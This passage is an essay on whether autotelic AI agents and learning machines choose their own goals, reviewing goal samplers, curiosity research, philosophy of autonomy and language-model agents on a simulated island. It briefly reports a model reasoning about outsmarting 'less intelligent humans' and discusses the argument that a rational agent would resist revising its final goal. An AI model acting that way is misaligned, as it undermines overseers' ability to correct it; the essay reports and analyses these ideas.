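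These results come from a small model in a purpose-built world, and Gaven and colleagues advise against generalising them to real-world settings. But they do show that an agent can learn to estimate its own abilities fairly accurately and use those estimates to select goals. The estimates also have to come from experience, because MAGELLAN did poorly when the team froze the language model that read the goals. This gives the agent a better claim to its estimates than if an expert had supplied them. It has no such claim to the rule that turns estimates into probabilities, because Gaven and colleagues wrote that rule.

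### Training the sampler itself

In some systems, the sampler is also learned. In *Absolute Zero*, Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2025) train one language model both to propose programming problems and to solve them. Each problem requires the model to predict a program's output, find an input that produces a given output, or write a program that fits several examples. A Python interpreter runs the code and checks the answers, so nobody needs to supply problems or solutions.

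The model gets one reward for solving a problem and another for proposing it. If *r* is the share of attempts at a problem that succeed, the reward for proposing it is 0 when *r* is 0 or 1, and 1 − *r* otherwise. Training therefore makes the model propose more problems that it solves only occasionally. No engineer wrote the resulting sampler, which is spread across the model's weights.

But engineers did write the reward, and it stays fixed throughout. Zhao and colleagues present it as an estimate of how much the model will learn from a problem, though it measures only how often the model succeeds now. For the arm's recent success rates in the table, the reward would be 0.05 for touching a block, 0.40 for two-block towers, 0.85 for three-block towers and 0 for the drawer. An arm trained on this reward would favour three-block towers, whereas the learning-progress formula favours two-block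 towers on the same record.

Training the proposer also made surprisingly little difference. The full system averaged 46.8% on coding and mathematics tests. A version trained only to solve problems, and prompted to propose them, averaged 45.4%. The score fell further, to 43.8%, when the proposer could not see examples of its earlier problems. In this case, seeing its earlier problems helped the agent more than being trained to propose new ones.

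A sampler can also leave out learning progress. *SUN* (Yang, Mustafin and colleagues, 2026) scores goals by multiplying reachability by novelty. Reachability is close to 1 for a goal the agent can reach in a few steps, falls with each further step, and is 0 for a goal it cannot reach. Novelty is 1 divided by the number of times the agent has visited the goal. If each step reduces reachability by 5%, a goal ten steps away that the agent has visited four times scores 0.15, and one forty steps away that it has visited once scores 0.13. The agent draws a batch of goals from its memory, pursues the one with the highest score, and drops it midway if it starts to look harder to reach than it did at first.

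Over the course of training, a typical run with SUN covered an average of 86% of the available goals, compared with 79% and 74% for two earlier methods, AdaGoal and DISCOVER, and 40% for random exploration. SUN can propose only goals the agent has already encountered, so it would never propose tower-building as a goal for a robot arm that had not already built a tower by accident.

### People track their progress too

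Ten, Kaushik and colleagues (2021), in *Humans monitor learning progress in curiosity-driven exploration*, tested whether people select activities in a similar way. They analysed data from 382 people who played an online game with four families of cartoon monsters. On each turn, a player picked a family, saw one of its members and guessed which of two foods it liked. In the two easiest families, a single visible feature determined the answer, though the monsters in one of them also varied in an irrelevant feature. In a harder family, the answer depended on two features together, and in the last family it was random. After 15 compulsory turns with each family, players chose freely among the families for 250 turns. They were paid one dollar however well they did.

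About half the players were told to learn as much as possible about all four families and knew that a test would follow. They spent 37% of their turns on the random family, more than on any other. The other players had no goal except to finish their turns, and they slightly favoured the easiest family. Even so, 52 of these 186 players mastered all three learnable families, compared with 88 of the 196 who expected a test.

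Ten and colleagues then fitted statistical models to each player's choices. One model used the player's recent success rate with each family, another used the recent change in that rate, and a third used both. The third model fitted best for more than 70% of players in each group, even after a penalty for its extra complexity. About 64% of players whose choices mainly followed progress mastered all three learnable families, compared with 35% of players who mainly sought out low success rates. The latter spent more time on the random family.

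This is good evidence that progress affects what people choose to practise, but it doesn't show that people generally seek progress. The average weight on progress was only slightly above zero and varied widely, so some players seem to have chosen against progress. The comparison of mastery rates is also correlational, because Ten and colleagues sorted players by the choices they had made rather than assigning them a strategy. *Contributions of expected learning progress and perceptual novelty to curiosity-driven exploration*, by Poli, Meyer and colleagues, provides further evidence that progress affects choice. People stayed longer in an environment when they were learning more from it, and both expected progress and novelty influenced where they went next.

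Presumably, few of these people had ever decided to let progress guide them. If they governed themselves anyway, an agent does not need to have written its own sampler to govern itself. But the experiment also points to a difference between the players and the arm. Players who expected a test tended to favour families where they often failed, while the others tended to favour families where they often succeeded. A few sentences of instruction changed what people looked for in an activity, whereas such instructions would not change the arm's formula.

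### A die, a borrowed list and a heating system

Two robot arms might start with identical code in different rooms, one of which has heavier blocks. A week later they are practising different things, and the engineer can't tell what either will try next without looking at its records. One could argue that this makes their goals their own, because each choice depends on what that arm has done and can do, and nobody settled it in advance.

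Unpredictability adds nothing to this argument, because a uniform sampler is harder to predict than the progress sampler. Drawing uniformly from the arm's four goals leaves two bits of uncertainty, whereas the probabilities in the table leave about 1.4. An engineer who always guessed "stack two blocks" would be right 58% of the time about the progress sampler and 25% about the uniform one. If being unpredictable made goals the arm's own, replacing the progress formula with a uniform draw would make them more so. Predictability also depends on what the predictor knows. Someone who reads the arm's records can calculate the probabilities exactly, and someone who also knows the state of its random number generator can predict the next goal with certainty.

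A goal may surprise an agent's designer without showing that the agent governs itself. Zhao and colleagues were surprised when one of their models produced reasoning about outsmarting "less intelligent humans". They took this as a reason to supervise such systems more closely, and it would be odd to credit the model with governing itself because of it.

The arm's sensitivity to its own competence is a better basis for the argument. Suppose the engineer records every goal that one arm draws and gives the list to the other, so that both arms practise the same things in the same order. If the first arm's gripper jams, its success rates fall and it soon changes what it practises, whereas the second arm would continue down the list if its own gripper jammed. The progress sampler therefore ties an arm's goals to its own condition, which neither a die nor a borrowed list can do.

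But a much simpler machine can have the same tie. An ordinary thermostat responds to the temperature it has helped to produce. Suppose a more elaborate one controls the heating in four rooms, each with its own target temperature. It records how far each room's temperature has moved in the past hour and uses the arm's formula to choose which room to heat next. If the changes are 0, 0.2, 0.1 and 0 degrees, the probabilities are those in the table. This thermostat has several goals, a test for each, a record of its own results and a random share. Its choices also influence its later choices, since heating a room changes the room's temperature. Yet few people would say that it governs itself when it chooses a room.

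Unlike the thermostat, the arm learns. Its earlier choices gave it the skills it has now, and those skills affect what it draws next. On Boden's account, this counts towards the arm's autonomy. But neither machine can question the formula, and a longer record only gives the arm more data to put into the formula.

### Picking and choosing

*Picking and Choosing* (Edna Ullmann-Margalit and Sidney Morgenbesser, 1977) distinguishes two ways of taking one option over another. Sunstein explains in *Picking vs. Choosing* that people *choose* when they decide for reasons, so that differences in their preferences determine what they take, and *pick* when they are indifferent. Ullmann-Margalit gives the example of a shopper facing a row of Campbell's soup cans, who has no reason to take one can over its neighbour.

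Ullmann-Margalit points out that picking is defined by evenly balanced reasons, whatever the stakes, so it doesn't have to be trivial. According to *The Concept of Picking*, a person whose reasons leave several options open falls back on a causal process that has nothing to do with reasons. That can be sensible, since a shopper who insisted on finding a reason might never finish shopping.

A uniform sampler at most picks goals rather than chooses them, and it may not even pick. The shopper is indifferent between two cans because both satisfy her preferences equally well, such as for tomato soup at a low price. If one can had a dent, she would probably take the other. A robot arm with a uniform sampler has no preferences for its possible goals to satisfy, so its draws are more like a lottery than like the shopper's pick.

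The progress sampler combines the two, since differences between the ratings set the odds and chance then determines the draw. In the table, the arm rates two-block towers twice as highly as three-block towers but still draws three-block towers almost a third of the time. SUN is closer to choosing, because once it has a batch of candidates, the differences between their scores determine which one it takes.

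In both cases, the ratings bring the draw closer to a choice, and they come from the selection criterion. Without a criterion, the sampler can only pick, and even with one, the arm chooses only if the ratings express its own preferences, which is the point in dispute. The claim that a sampler is enough for self-determination therefore depends on an unstated selection criterion.

A defender might reply that picking doesn't threaten self-government, since the shopper still governs herself when she grabs a can without a reason. Ullmann-Margalit suggests that picking may underlie "what we are", which could mean that some of our deepest commitments began without a deciding reason. If so, we can't dismiss the arm's goals merely because chance helped to select them. But the shopper picks among cans she has already judged good enough, and someone who picks a way of life can use it to judge later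 options. When the arm draws a goal at random, it gets a goal for one attempt but no standard for judging the next.

### Curiosity without choosing what to be curious about

*Sampling Is Not Curiosity* draws a similar division from an engineering perspective. Its curious agent must predict how the environment will respond and act to improve those predictions. It must also improve them during an episode, using what it observes there, and retain what it has learned after those observations leave its context window, the text the model can take into account. For open-ended curiosity, the agent must also decide for itself what to investigate.

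Raising a language model's temperature, which controls how randomly it selects words, does not change its predictions about the world. The paper gives the example of an agent studying a new material. A stochastic agent might produce many hypotheses and test them in arbitrary order. A curious agent would predict what each experiment would show under each hypothesis, then run the experiment that best distinguished the hypotheses.

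The paper also proposes a test of whether an agent acts to learn. An experimenter offers the agent two actions that are about equally useful for its task, one more informative than the other. A curious agent should prefer the informative action, and the preference should disappear when the experimenter removes the signal that rewards learning. An agent with a uniform sampler would show no such preference.

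MAGELLAN does considerably better. It predicts whether the agent's attempts will succeed, updates those predictions from the results, favours goals for which the predictions are changing, and stores what it learns in the model's weights. However, it seeks changes in skill, so strictly speaking it may not act to improve its predictions. Absolute Zero has more trouble meeting the requirement to improve during an episode. The paper argues that ordinary reinforcement learning improves a model between episodes, whereas a curious agent has to revise its predictions in time to affect what it does next.

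Deciding what to investigate is the hardest condition to meet. The paper's closest example is AutoDiscovery, which selects its own research questions without a stated goal, but only about data that people have given it. In the paper's terms, an agent can be curious and still depend on others to decide what is worth investigating. MAGELLAN is an example, because Gaven and colleagues supplied both its goals and the standard it uses to rank them.

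### What a sampler adds to a supplied standard

Suppose a piano teacher tells a student to practise each evening whichever piece has changed most over the past week. The teacher could not have written out the schedule, because only the student knows how each piece has been going. When the student plays a waltz, nobody has dictated that piece, and he has selected it over others by applying the rule to his own experience. The same is true of the arm when it samples a two-block tower as its goal. The two weaker claims about goal-setting, that no one dictated the goal and that the agent selected it, can therefore both be true even when someone else supplied the standard.

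They can also both be true of an arm whose engineer wrote the sampler, because the arm's own record determines the odds, whoever wrote the code that reads that record. When the sampler is trained, as Absolute Zero does, the engineer no longer writes that code, but the standard is no more the agent's own. If Zhao and colleagues reversed the reward to favour easy problems, further training would presumably lead the same proposer to generate easy ones.

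People don't write their own samplers either. Ideas about what to do next come to mind through memory, habit and chance, and a person can govern herself by rejecting most of them. A sampler written by someone else becomes a problem when it leaves out goals that the agent's own standard would favour. An engineer could steer the agent away from throwing a block by writing a sampler that never proposes it, just as a host can steer a guest toward tea by hiding the coffee. To govern itself, an agent needs a sampler that offers a real range of goals to judge by its own standard, but it does not need to have written that sampler.

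Unlike the arm, the student can also set his rule aside. If he has a concert on Friday, he can decide that the teacher's rule is a bad one for this week and practise the concert piece, even though his playing of it has stopped changing. There might be equally good reasons for the arm to set its rule aside, but it couldn't act on them until an engineer changed the formula.

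## Whether the agent must author its selection criterion

The piano student can set aside his teacher's rule because he has another standard to judge it by, which is how well he will play on Friday. The robot arm has no second standard, and one could argue that this matters more than its goal space or its sampler. An agent governs its aims by judging which are worth having, and the goal space and sampler only supply goals for it to judge. If a designer supplied the standard of judgement, the agent pursues the designer's aim through many small goals. On this argument, an arm that follows a learning-progress formula has only one real aim, its engineer's aim of producing a skilled arm. It would have to write its own criterion to govern itself.

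### Judging, serving and pursuing someone else's aim

*Autonomy, Self-appraisal, and the Motive of Care* disputes the claim that governing one's aims means judging them. It argues that no procedure of rational reflection makes an agent autonomous, and that an autonomous agent's actions flow from her substantive commitments. A father who leaves work when he hears that his daughter is ill may never ask whether her health is a worthwhile aim. But his commitment to her still determines which aim he pursues, so it functions as a selection criterion. The claim that governing one's aims means judging them therefore still holds if "judging" covers anything that ranks an agent's aims, whether or not the agent reflects.

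The claim that the space and the sampler only serve the criterion also needs qualifying, since anyone who knows a person's standard can steer her by controlling her options. Still, the criterion seems to matter more. Someone who emigrates may lose most of her old options but choose among the new ones by the same values. Beth, the philosopher whose dean had her brainwashed, kept her options but lost her values, and she seems to have lost much more control over her life than the emigrant.

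The weakest step is the inference that the aim is the designer's because the standard was supplied. Popa (2021) defends a similar inference in *Human Goals are Constitutive of Agency in Artificial Intelligence (AI)*. In her example, software that monitors a user's mental health might recognise a warning sign that nobody programmed and decide to advise the user to seek help. Popa holds that any goals such a system sets for itself are sub-goals of higher-level goals that people set, such as improving the user's well-being.

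That description fits the software better than it fits the arm. The software advises the user as a means to her well-being, so the advice has no purpose if she is already well. But while the arm builds a tower, its policy and achievement test concern only blocks, and nothing in the arm represents "become more skilled" as a goal. The formula ranks towers above pushes much as a climber's taste for hard routes ranks one mountain above another. She doesn't climb mountains as a means of satisfying her taste. If her parents encouraged the taste to keep her fit, she need not share that aim.

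An agent with a supplied criterion can therefore serve its designer's aim without having that aim. But the designer's standard still determines which goals it selects, and that may be enough to deny that the agent governs itself. One reply is that a supplied standard can become one's own. Suppose a master carpenter teaches an apprentice that the best joint is the tightest. She works by this rule for years, notices that very tight joints crack in dry winters, and starts leaving a small gap in some of them. She didn't invent the standard, but she now holds the amended version because it has held up in her own testing.

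A standard that changes with experience isn't necessarily the agent's own. In *What if*, Rolf and Crook imagine a household robot that bakes a cake without instructions because it predicts that its owner will be grateful. Some of its motivators, such as self-sustenance, are built in, while the people around it shape others, such as the need for social acceptance, so its standard would come partly from its own life. But Rolf and Crook warn that the robot could pick up bad standards in the same way, and they cite Stanley Milgram's experiments on obedience. A robot that simply absorbed its owner's tastes would not have found something wrong with its standard and changed it for that reason, as the carpenter did.

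### Criteria that people write by hand

*Interestingness as an Inductive Heuristic for Future Compression Progress* (Herrmann and Schmidhuber, 2026) compares the main formulas that engineers have proposed for what makes a goal or an observation interesting. Besides novelty and learning progress, it covers information gain and compression progress. Information gain favours whatever most changes the agent's beliefs. Compression progress favours whatever helps the agent shorten its description of everything it has observed. This description consists of a model and the data that the model leaves unexplained, and both count towards its length.

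Suppose the arm has pushed blocks near the edge of the table 1,000 times and uses one bit per push to record whether the block fell. It then discovers that a block falls when more than half of it is over the edge. If the rule takes 200 bits to store and predicts every result, the arm no longer needs the 1,000 bits, so it has made 800 bits of progress, and finding the same rule again would add no more.

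Herrmann and Schmidhuber object that such formulas measure progress only after the agent has spent the effort, but an agent needs a forecast to choose what to do next. They therefore define interestingness as *expected future* compression progress. They study the length of the shortest program that can produce a string of data within a given number of steps. As the number of steps rises, this length falls in sudden drops. They prove that the chance of another drop falls exponentially with the time since the last one, and simulations of three simple kinds of computer support this. An arm that used this result would have good reason to lose interest in the locked drawer, since a long period without progress is evidence that little remains.

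The value that a criterion of this kind gives depends heavily on the agent. The same rule about falling blocks is worth 800 bits to one arm and nothing to another that has already learned it. Herrmann and Schmidhuber say that an open-ended learner must be "fully autonomous". They take this to rule out human filtering and hand-crafted curricula, but it still allows a criterion that people wrote. Their learner would decide for itself what is interesting only in the sense that the numbers in their formula come from its own history.

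### Criteria borrowed from human writing

OMNI takes its criterion from a language model partly because hand-written formulas tend to fail. Zhang and colleagues point out that an agent rewarded for novelty can produce endless trivial variations, and one rewarded for learning progress might rearrange silverware forever. They expect a language model to do better because it has learned from a huge amount of text in which people describe what they find interesting or boring.

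In Crafter, a Minecraft-like world, OMNI's agents learned 14 of the 15 interesting tasks, compared with 9 for learning progress alone and 3 for uniform sampling. These are medians over ten runs, and a task counted as learned if the agent succeeded at least 20% of the time. Including the boring tasks, OMNI's agents learned 82, compared with 55 and 4. The language model did almost as well as an "oracle" built to judge interestingness perfectly. But the team had decided in advance which tasks were interesting, and most of the boring tasks differed from an interesting one only in a number. The experiment shows that a language model can reproduce an obvious human judgement, which is much easier than judging an unfamiliar case.

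*OMNI-EPIC* (Faldor, Cully and colleagues, 2024) has language models write almost everything else too. The system keeps an archive of tasks that simulated robots have learned or failed to learn. A language model reads some related tasks from the archive and proposes a new one in words, such as crossing a bridge with moving segments. A language model then writes the code for the simulated world, the reward and a separate test of success. Before any training starts, a second check compares the new task with the most similar ones in the archive and discards it if it isn't interestingly new.

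In one run, the robots learned 16 tasks and failed at 6, and the final check discarded one. After a robot failed to get through a field of obstacles, the system proposed a version with fewer obstacles. In a study with 50 participants, people agreed with the success test 72.7% of the time. When Faldor and colleagues removed both the request for interesting tasks and the final check, the system produced less diverse tasks. It also produced fewer tasks that were new, learnable and interesting, but a language model decided what counted as interesting, so this second result partly measures the system against its own standard.

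OMNI-EPIC comes close to writing its own goal space, within the limits of one physics simulator, and it writes its own achievement tests. It would be a strong candidate for self-government if writing those parts were enough. But it is prompted to look for interesting tasks, and its standard for what is interesting comes from human writing. OMNI's prompt even states an "ultimate goal": "to learn as many interestingly different skills as possible".

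The borrowed standard doesn't simply belong to the designers either. They chose it, but millions of other people wrote the text behind it. In this respect, OMNI is like a child who picks up a sense of what matters from the surrounding culture. Herrmann and Schmidhuber worry instead that the standard may not suit the agent. A task that teaches a person a lot may teach a machine little, and a language model is not especially good at predicting what that machine could still learn. A better fit would make the criterion more useful but wouldn't settle whose it is, since the learning-progress formula fits the arm very well even though an engineer wrote it.

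### Criteria that an outer process selects

People didn't get their most basic preferences from an engineer. As *Intrinsic Motivation in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) observes, nature defines no reward function for living things, so evolution must have produced their preferences. Singh, Lewis and Barto (2009), in *Where Do Rewards Come From?*, turned this idea into a method. They start with a learning agent, a range of environments and a *fitness function F*, which scores the agent's whole life. The agent never sees *F*. It learns from a reward function *r*, and the best reward function is the one whose agents have the highest expected fitness:

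best *r* = arg max E[*F*(*h*)].

Here *h* is the history of an agent that learns from *r* in an environment drawn at random from the range, and "arg max" means the *r* with the highest expected score.

In one experiment by Singh and colleagues, an agent lived for 75,000 steps in a small grid with food in one corner and water in another. Its fitness rose by one for each step it was not hungry. Drinking did not itself raise fitness, but the agent could not eat while it was thirsty. They tried 3,240 reward functions, and every one that beat the best reward based on eating alone also penalised thirst. The penalty had to be about right, because agents penalised too heavily for thirst drank when they should have been eating.

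The other experiment put food in two boxes. An agent had to open a closed box and eat at once, before the food escaped. In one condition, no food appeared for the first 10,000 steps, so the agent could not gain fitness in that period. The best of 54,000 reward functions still rewarded opening boxes. Its agents opened empty boxes for the first half of their lives, which prepared them to get the food once it appeared.

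This behaviour looks a lot like play, and it shows how far an agent's criterion can differ from the aim behind it. The agents in effect cared about opening boxes, even empty ones, although Singh and colleagues cared about eating. An agent with this reward function was not pursuing fitness, just as people who enjoy music are not doing it to have descendants. But the agents took no part in the search for the reward function either. Singh and colleagues picked the fitness function, and a program tried out the rewards one after another.

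A search of this kind may also produce a criterion that isn't specific to one agent. *Found by Search, Broken by a Shortcut* (2026) describes later work in which researchers learned rewards over many agent lifetimes, and the rewards also helped other kinds of agents. Tracing a criterion further back need not lead to an agent that chose it. *Illuminating the Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning under Evolutionary Light* (2025) notes that even theories that derive reward from homeostasis rely on evolution to explain where an organism's limits came from.

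### A search for what is interesting in mathematics

*Learning Interestingness in Automated Mathematical Theory Formation* (Tsoukalas, Saha and colleagues, 2025) applies the same two-level idea to a selection criterion in the full sense, a measure of which mathematical ideas are worth developing. Its system, FERMAT, starts with a few definitions and uses rules to produce new ones. For example, it can put "there is a *z* such that" in front of "*x* times *z* equals *y*" to define "*x* divides *y*". Other rules produce conjectures, which an automatic prover tries to settle. The number of possible definitions grows so quickly that the system needs a way to choose which to build on.

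An *interestingness measure I* is a short program that gives each definition, conjecture or theorem a score, based on everything the system has found so far. A policy uses the scores to choose its next step. To judge the measure itself, Tsoukalas and colleagues made a list of results that people already consider important. It had 180 entries from an introductory textbook on number theory, and a similar list for finite fields had 67. The outer reward *R* is 1 when the system produces an entry on the list and 0 otherwise. The search looks for

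best *I* = arg max E[Σ γᵗ · *R*(*S*ₜ, *a*ₜ)],

where *S*ₜ is the body of mathematics at step *t* and *a*ₜ is the step the policy takes from there. The expectation covers runs that *I* guides, and γ is a number between 0 and 1 that can make later discoveries count for less.

In the search, a language model, GPT-4o-mini, reads some of the best programs so far and writes new ones, and the system keeps those that lead to more entries on the list. An existing method, FunSearch, did the same. Tsoukalas and colleagues added a stage in which the language model picks out useful pieces of successful programs and stores them for reuse, and called the result EvoAbstract. The numbers below are the average number of listed entries the system found in a 60-second run.

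| Measure that guided the system | From zero, successor and equality | From basic arithmetic | In a finite field of 27 elements |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (random steps) | 4.7 | 4.4 | 2.3 |
| Comprehensibility (fewer construction steps score higher) | 8.2 | 8.6 | 5.4 |
| Best of 64 programs that GPT-4o wrote without a search | 8.2 | 9.5 | 3.5 |
| FunSearch | 10.2 | 22.4 | 11.3 |
| EvoAbstract | 9.6 | 24.0 | 9.8 |

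Searching clearly helped, most of all when the system started from basic arithmetic. There is little evidence that storing pieces of programs improved the final score, since FunSearch did better from two of the three starting points and EvoAbstract's results from arithmetic varied widely over only four attempts. Storing them did make the programs easier to read. The system defined addition, multiplication and divisibility when it started from zero, successor and equality, and it reached prime numbers when it started from arithmetic. The measures also had obvious faults. They gave equality such high scores that the system produced many empty or redundant statements, and it found few of the listed conjectures.

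No person wrote these measures, and some of them combine ideas in ways no designer had specified. One rates a definition partly by the variety of rules used to build it. But Tsoukalas and colleagues chose the list that determined which measures survived. A measure that led to valuable new mathematics would have received no credit for it. If they had used a book of number puzzles instead of the textbook, the same search would presumably have produced measures that favored puzzles. The policy that used a measure also could not reject it, because the search took place outside the runs. A criterion can therefore be learned without the agent that uses it having any say in what was learned.

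### How much of a person's taste is her own

*What makes a theorem interesting?* (Silvère Gangloff, November 2026) tests how well such measures match what people select. Gangloff used Mathlib, a large library of computer-checked mathematics, and recorded which theorems contributors had marked as main results, which appeared on lists of important theorems, and which had names. He then tried to predict these choices from features available as soon as a theorem is proved, such as the length of its proof.

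He scored each method by how often it ranked a selected theorem above an unselected one from the same branch of mathematics, so guessing would score 50%. For main results, the ratio of proof length to statement length, a popular measure of interestingness, scored 68.5%, and all the features together scored 78.3%. A language model that read only the statements scored 75.9%, and combining it with the features gave 81.3%. The language model's advantage came mostly from information about which theorems people teach and list as landmarks, which supports OMNI's assumption that such models have absorbed human judgements. How often later proofs used a theorem added almost nothing.

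Gangloff also compared the people who made the selections by fitting one set of weights shared by everyone and a small adjustment for each group. The shared weights alone kept 91% of the predictive signal for main results, 99% for lists and 98% for names. They gave higher scores to theorems whose proofs are long relative to their statements and draw on several branches of mathematics. He found no preferences specific to particular branches. In a separate collection of research papers, individual authors had stable preferences of their own, but these were small compared with the preferences they shared.

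These results describe what people pick out, which is only a proxy for what they find interesting. The features also miss a good deal, since they barely distinguished a real theorem from dull variants of it written by a language model. Even so, the results count against strictly requiring an agent to author its own criterion. Mathematicians are about as free as anyone to decide what is worth pursuing, yet most of what the study could measure of their taste was shared. They presumably learned it from teachers and colleagues. If they govern themselves in choosing problems, it can't be because each of them created a criterion from scratch.

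### Choosing a criterion takes a criterion

An agent could write its first criterion from scratch only at random. To prefer one criterion to another, it would need a further standard, and to choose that standard it would need another, which is the same regress that the tower-building arm faced. Either the agent received its first standard from somewhere else, or it adopted one for no reason, or there was no first standard and the agent never finishes choosing.

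Galen Strawson made an argument of this kind famous in *The Impossibility of Moral Responsibility* (1994). Like Kane, he ties ultimate responsibility for an action to responsibility for the character behind it. But he argues that people would have had to choose that character by principles they had also chosen, which requires an infinite series of choices that no finite being can make. Noggle (2005), in *Autonomy and The Paradox of Self-Creation*, addresses the corresponding problem for autonomy. People do eventually stop questioning their desires, but *Rationality and the Structure of the Self, Volume I* argues that stopping because one is tired or unwilling to go on is arbitrary, and that ending the series with any authority would require criteria for which final ends are rational.

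One reply accepts that the agent starts with inherited standards but denies that this matters as much as the argument assumes. Suppose the arm has two standards, learning progress and a preference for skills that it still has the next day. It uses the second to correct the mistake that morning sunlight causes in the first, because the apparent gains disappear overnight. Later it finds that the second has made it neglect skills that take weeks to settle, and it uses the first to correct that. Each time, it judges one standard by the other. After enough changes, little of the original pair may remain.

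Gradual revision lets the arm judge each of its standards at some point, whereas the arm that rewrites its criterion every night to get taller towers can never revise the standard of tower height. Strawson could reply that where the arm ends up still depends on where it began. That is true, and it shows that the arm is not the ultimate source of its aims, but not that it fails to govern them. A country that has amended every article of its inherited constitution seems to govern itself, even though it inherited the amendment procedure too.

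Callard (2018), in *The Problem of Self-Creation*, adapts Strawson's argument into a harder problem for this reply. If a person's new values follow from her old ones, she is only working out the consequences of who she already was. If they don't follow, she has not brought about the change. Callard's solution is that earlier values can depend on later ones. Someone who starts listening to opera because she suspects that it has value does not yet value it properly. She is trying to become a person who does, and her efforts make sense in terms of the love of opera she hopes to have. The arm's designers have nothing like this yet, since the arm's formula can rate only the progress it has already measured.

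David Schmidtz argued in *Choosing Ends* (1994) that people can have the aim of acquiring aims. A student may want a career to devote herself to, and settle on medicine for that reason. Once she is a doctor, she treats patients for their own sake, not as a way of having a career. An autotelic agent has this aim almost literally, because its designers built it to have goals. Schmidtz's point helps against the charge that all its goals merely serve its designers, since an agent can adopt a goal in order to have goals and then pursue that goal for its own sake. But the student didn't choose to want something to devote herself to, so the first standard for choosing aims is still inherited.

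Elijah Millgram's *On Being Bored Out of Your Mind* (2004) treats interest and boredom as guides to which ends to keep. A lawyer who finds after ten years that her cases bore her has learned something about her ends that she could not have worked out in advance. The learning-progress formula imitates this well, since a goal's rating falls once the arm has mastered it. But the lawyer can get bored with winning, which was her standard for choosing cases, whereas the arm has no way to drop learning progress as its standard. She can also distrust her boredom, perhaps because she is exhausted, and see whether it lasts after a holiday.

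### Whether an agent would ever want to revise its final goal

All these replies assume that an agent could have a reason to change its most basic standard. Stephen Omohundro and Nick Bostrom have both defended a well-known argument in artificial intelligence that a rational agent could not. Such an agent judges every action by its final goal, the one that all its other goals serve, and changing that goal is itself an action. An agent that stops wanting something is less likely to bring it about, so the change is a bad one by the agent's current goal. The agent therefore keeps its goal, however clever it becomes. In Bostrom's example, a superintelligent machine with the goal of making paper clips turns the whole universe into paper clips.

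People do change their basic aims, as when someone gives up a political cause to devote herself to her family. Defenders of the argument answer that she never had a single final goal, because evolution left humans with muddled motives. Totschnig grants that this is sometimes true but thinks the argument still fails, because it assumes that an agent's final goal is independent of its understanding of the world.

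Totschnig argues that an agent understands its goal in terms of what it believes. For example, whether a machine would count something as a paper clip when there is no paper left, and nobody left to clip it, would depend on its views about what gives a word its meaning. Exact technical definitions don't remove the problem. Physicists define the metre by the distance light travels in a vacuum, and that definition relies on a theory that might turn out to be confused. Someone told to collect phlogiston, a substance chemists once believed in, would have to reinterpret the instruction or give up. Totschnig concludes that a learning machine would in practice decide for itself what its goal was.

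This shows that a goal's meaning can shift in ways its designers didn't expect, but such a shift doesn't mean that the agent governs its goals. If the arm's idea of a tower slowly widened to include heaps, its goals would change without the arm having judged anything.

Totschnig's other argument does concern judgement. He argues that a machine with a general understanding of the world would understand what goals are. It would know that an agent has reason to pursue a goal only if some value supports it, and it would drop a goal that no value it recognised could support. But understanding that a goal lacks support may not be enough to make an agent drop it. A historian can understand why a medieval knight thought an insult called for a duel without wanting to fight one. Bostrom could say that a machine might likewise understand human ideas about values and go on making paper clips. If the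 machine does care whether its goal has support, then that concern ranks above the goal, and making paper clips was never its final goal. The question then becomes whether the machine could revise its values, and the regress starts again.

Dennis (2020), in *Computational Goals, Values and Decision-Making*, disagrees with both sides. She points out that no agent can predict the consequences of its actions perfectly, so even one that would never knowingly change its goal might do so by mistake. Many practical systems also don't simply pick the action with the highest expected score, but may settle for one that is good enough or avoid one that is too risky. But she doubts that an agent needs to change its final goal to be fully autonomous. Many people would call a machine autonomous if its fixed goal was to serve humanity and it made paper clips for a while, judged that there were enough, and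 turned to something else.

Dennis's machine has a better claim to having goals of its own than one that only makes paper clips, because serving people is a broad goal that leaves it much to work out. If a mistake changed that goal, the claim would be no stronger, because the machine would not have controlled the change. The claim depends more on whether the machine could recognise that its idea of serving people was bad, for instance because it made them dependent, and then act on that.

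The argument of Omohundro and Bostrom also covers only agents that plan ahead and judge each plan by how well it would fulfil their final goal. An arm that planned all its actions to maximise learning progress might well refuse a new criterion. The ordinary arm uses its criterion only to rank candidates for its next goal. If an engineer added "change my criterion" to its goal space, along with a way to attempt it, the arm would rate that goal like any other, by how fast its success rate was changing. It might practise rewriting its criterion simply because it was getting better at doing so. Nothing would stop it from revising the criterion, but it would have no reason to prefer a better one to a worse one.

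## Language-model agents left without a task

Unlike the robot arm, an agent that runs on a language model can write out reasons for and against a standard. But its parts are much harder to separate, because one trained network serves as the goal space, the sampler and the criterion. Suppose such an agent has a body in a simulated world and writes that it will spell its name in blocks. The same network supplied the description of that outcome, produced this idea instead of another, and treated it as worth pursuing.

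The text that the network reads can affect both which goals an agent proposes and which it treats as worth trying. One agent on a simulated island had recorded as a fact that it could not put down a certain rock. While it relied on that record, it was unlikely to propose building a staircase with the rock, and would probably have rejected the idea as hopeless. It later found that it could put the rock down, and used it as a step to reach the island's highest point. Because changing one sentence in a memory file can alter both the agent's proposals and its judgments of them, editing the file is not a clean way to change either one alone.

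The source of an agent's tasks was easier to identify in early systems. Voyager (2023) used a language model to explore the game Minecraft. Cloos and colleagues report that a prompt set up an automatic curriculum and that the system stored working programs as skills for later use. The model acted as the goal sampler, and the designers' prompt supplied at least part of the selection criterion. Later experiments dropped the request for a curriculum to see whether agents would take up activities anyway.

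### Thirteen agents on one island

Cloos and colleagues built an agent called Eko from an ordinary coding assistant, Claude Code, running Claude Opus 4.7. Eko acts on an island that has platforms of different heights, twelve cubes, a ring and a rock. It reads their positions as text and acts with six commands, such as jump, pick up and throw. Each session starts with the word "Begin", and whenever Eko stops, it receives an automatic message to continue doing whatever it wants. Every hour, a program clears the conversation and resets the island but keeps Eko's own files, including one for past events and one for knowledge and techniques.

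Thirteen of these agents ran for thirty hours each, from identical starting conditions. They built towers, climbed, arranged cubes into pictures and tested the physics of the island. One used the ring as a basketball hoop and set up ten blocks as bowling pins. Some also did nothing for a while. One wrote, after building a spiral galaxy, that it was resting on its edge, and answered each automatic message with a single full stop.

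The agents soon diverged. Eight of the thirteen reached the Spire, the island's highest point, the first in its second hour and the last in its thirtieth. Agent 12 never stepped onto a platform. It laid a figure on the ground in each of 25 consecutive sessions, usually after checking its list of earlier figures to avoid repeating a shape. The figures included a butterfly, an anchor and a sailboat to go with it.

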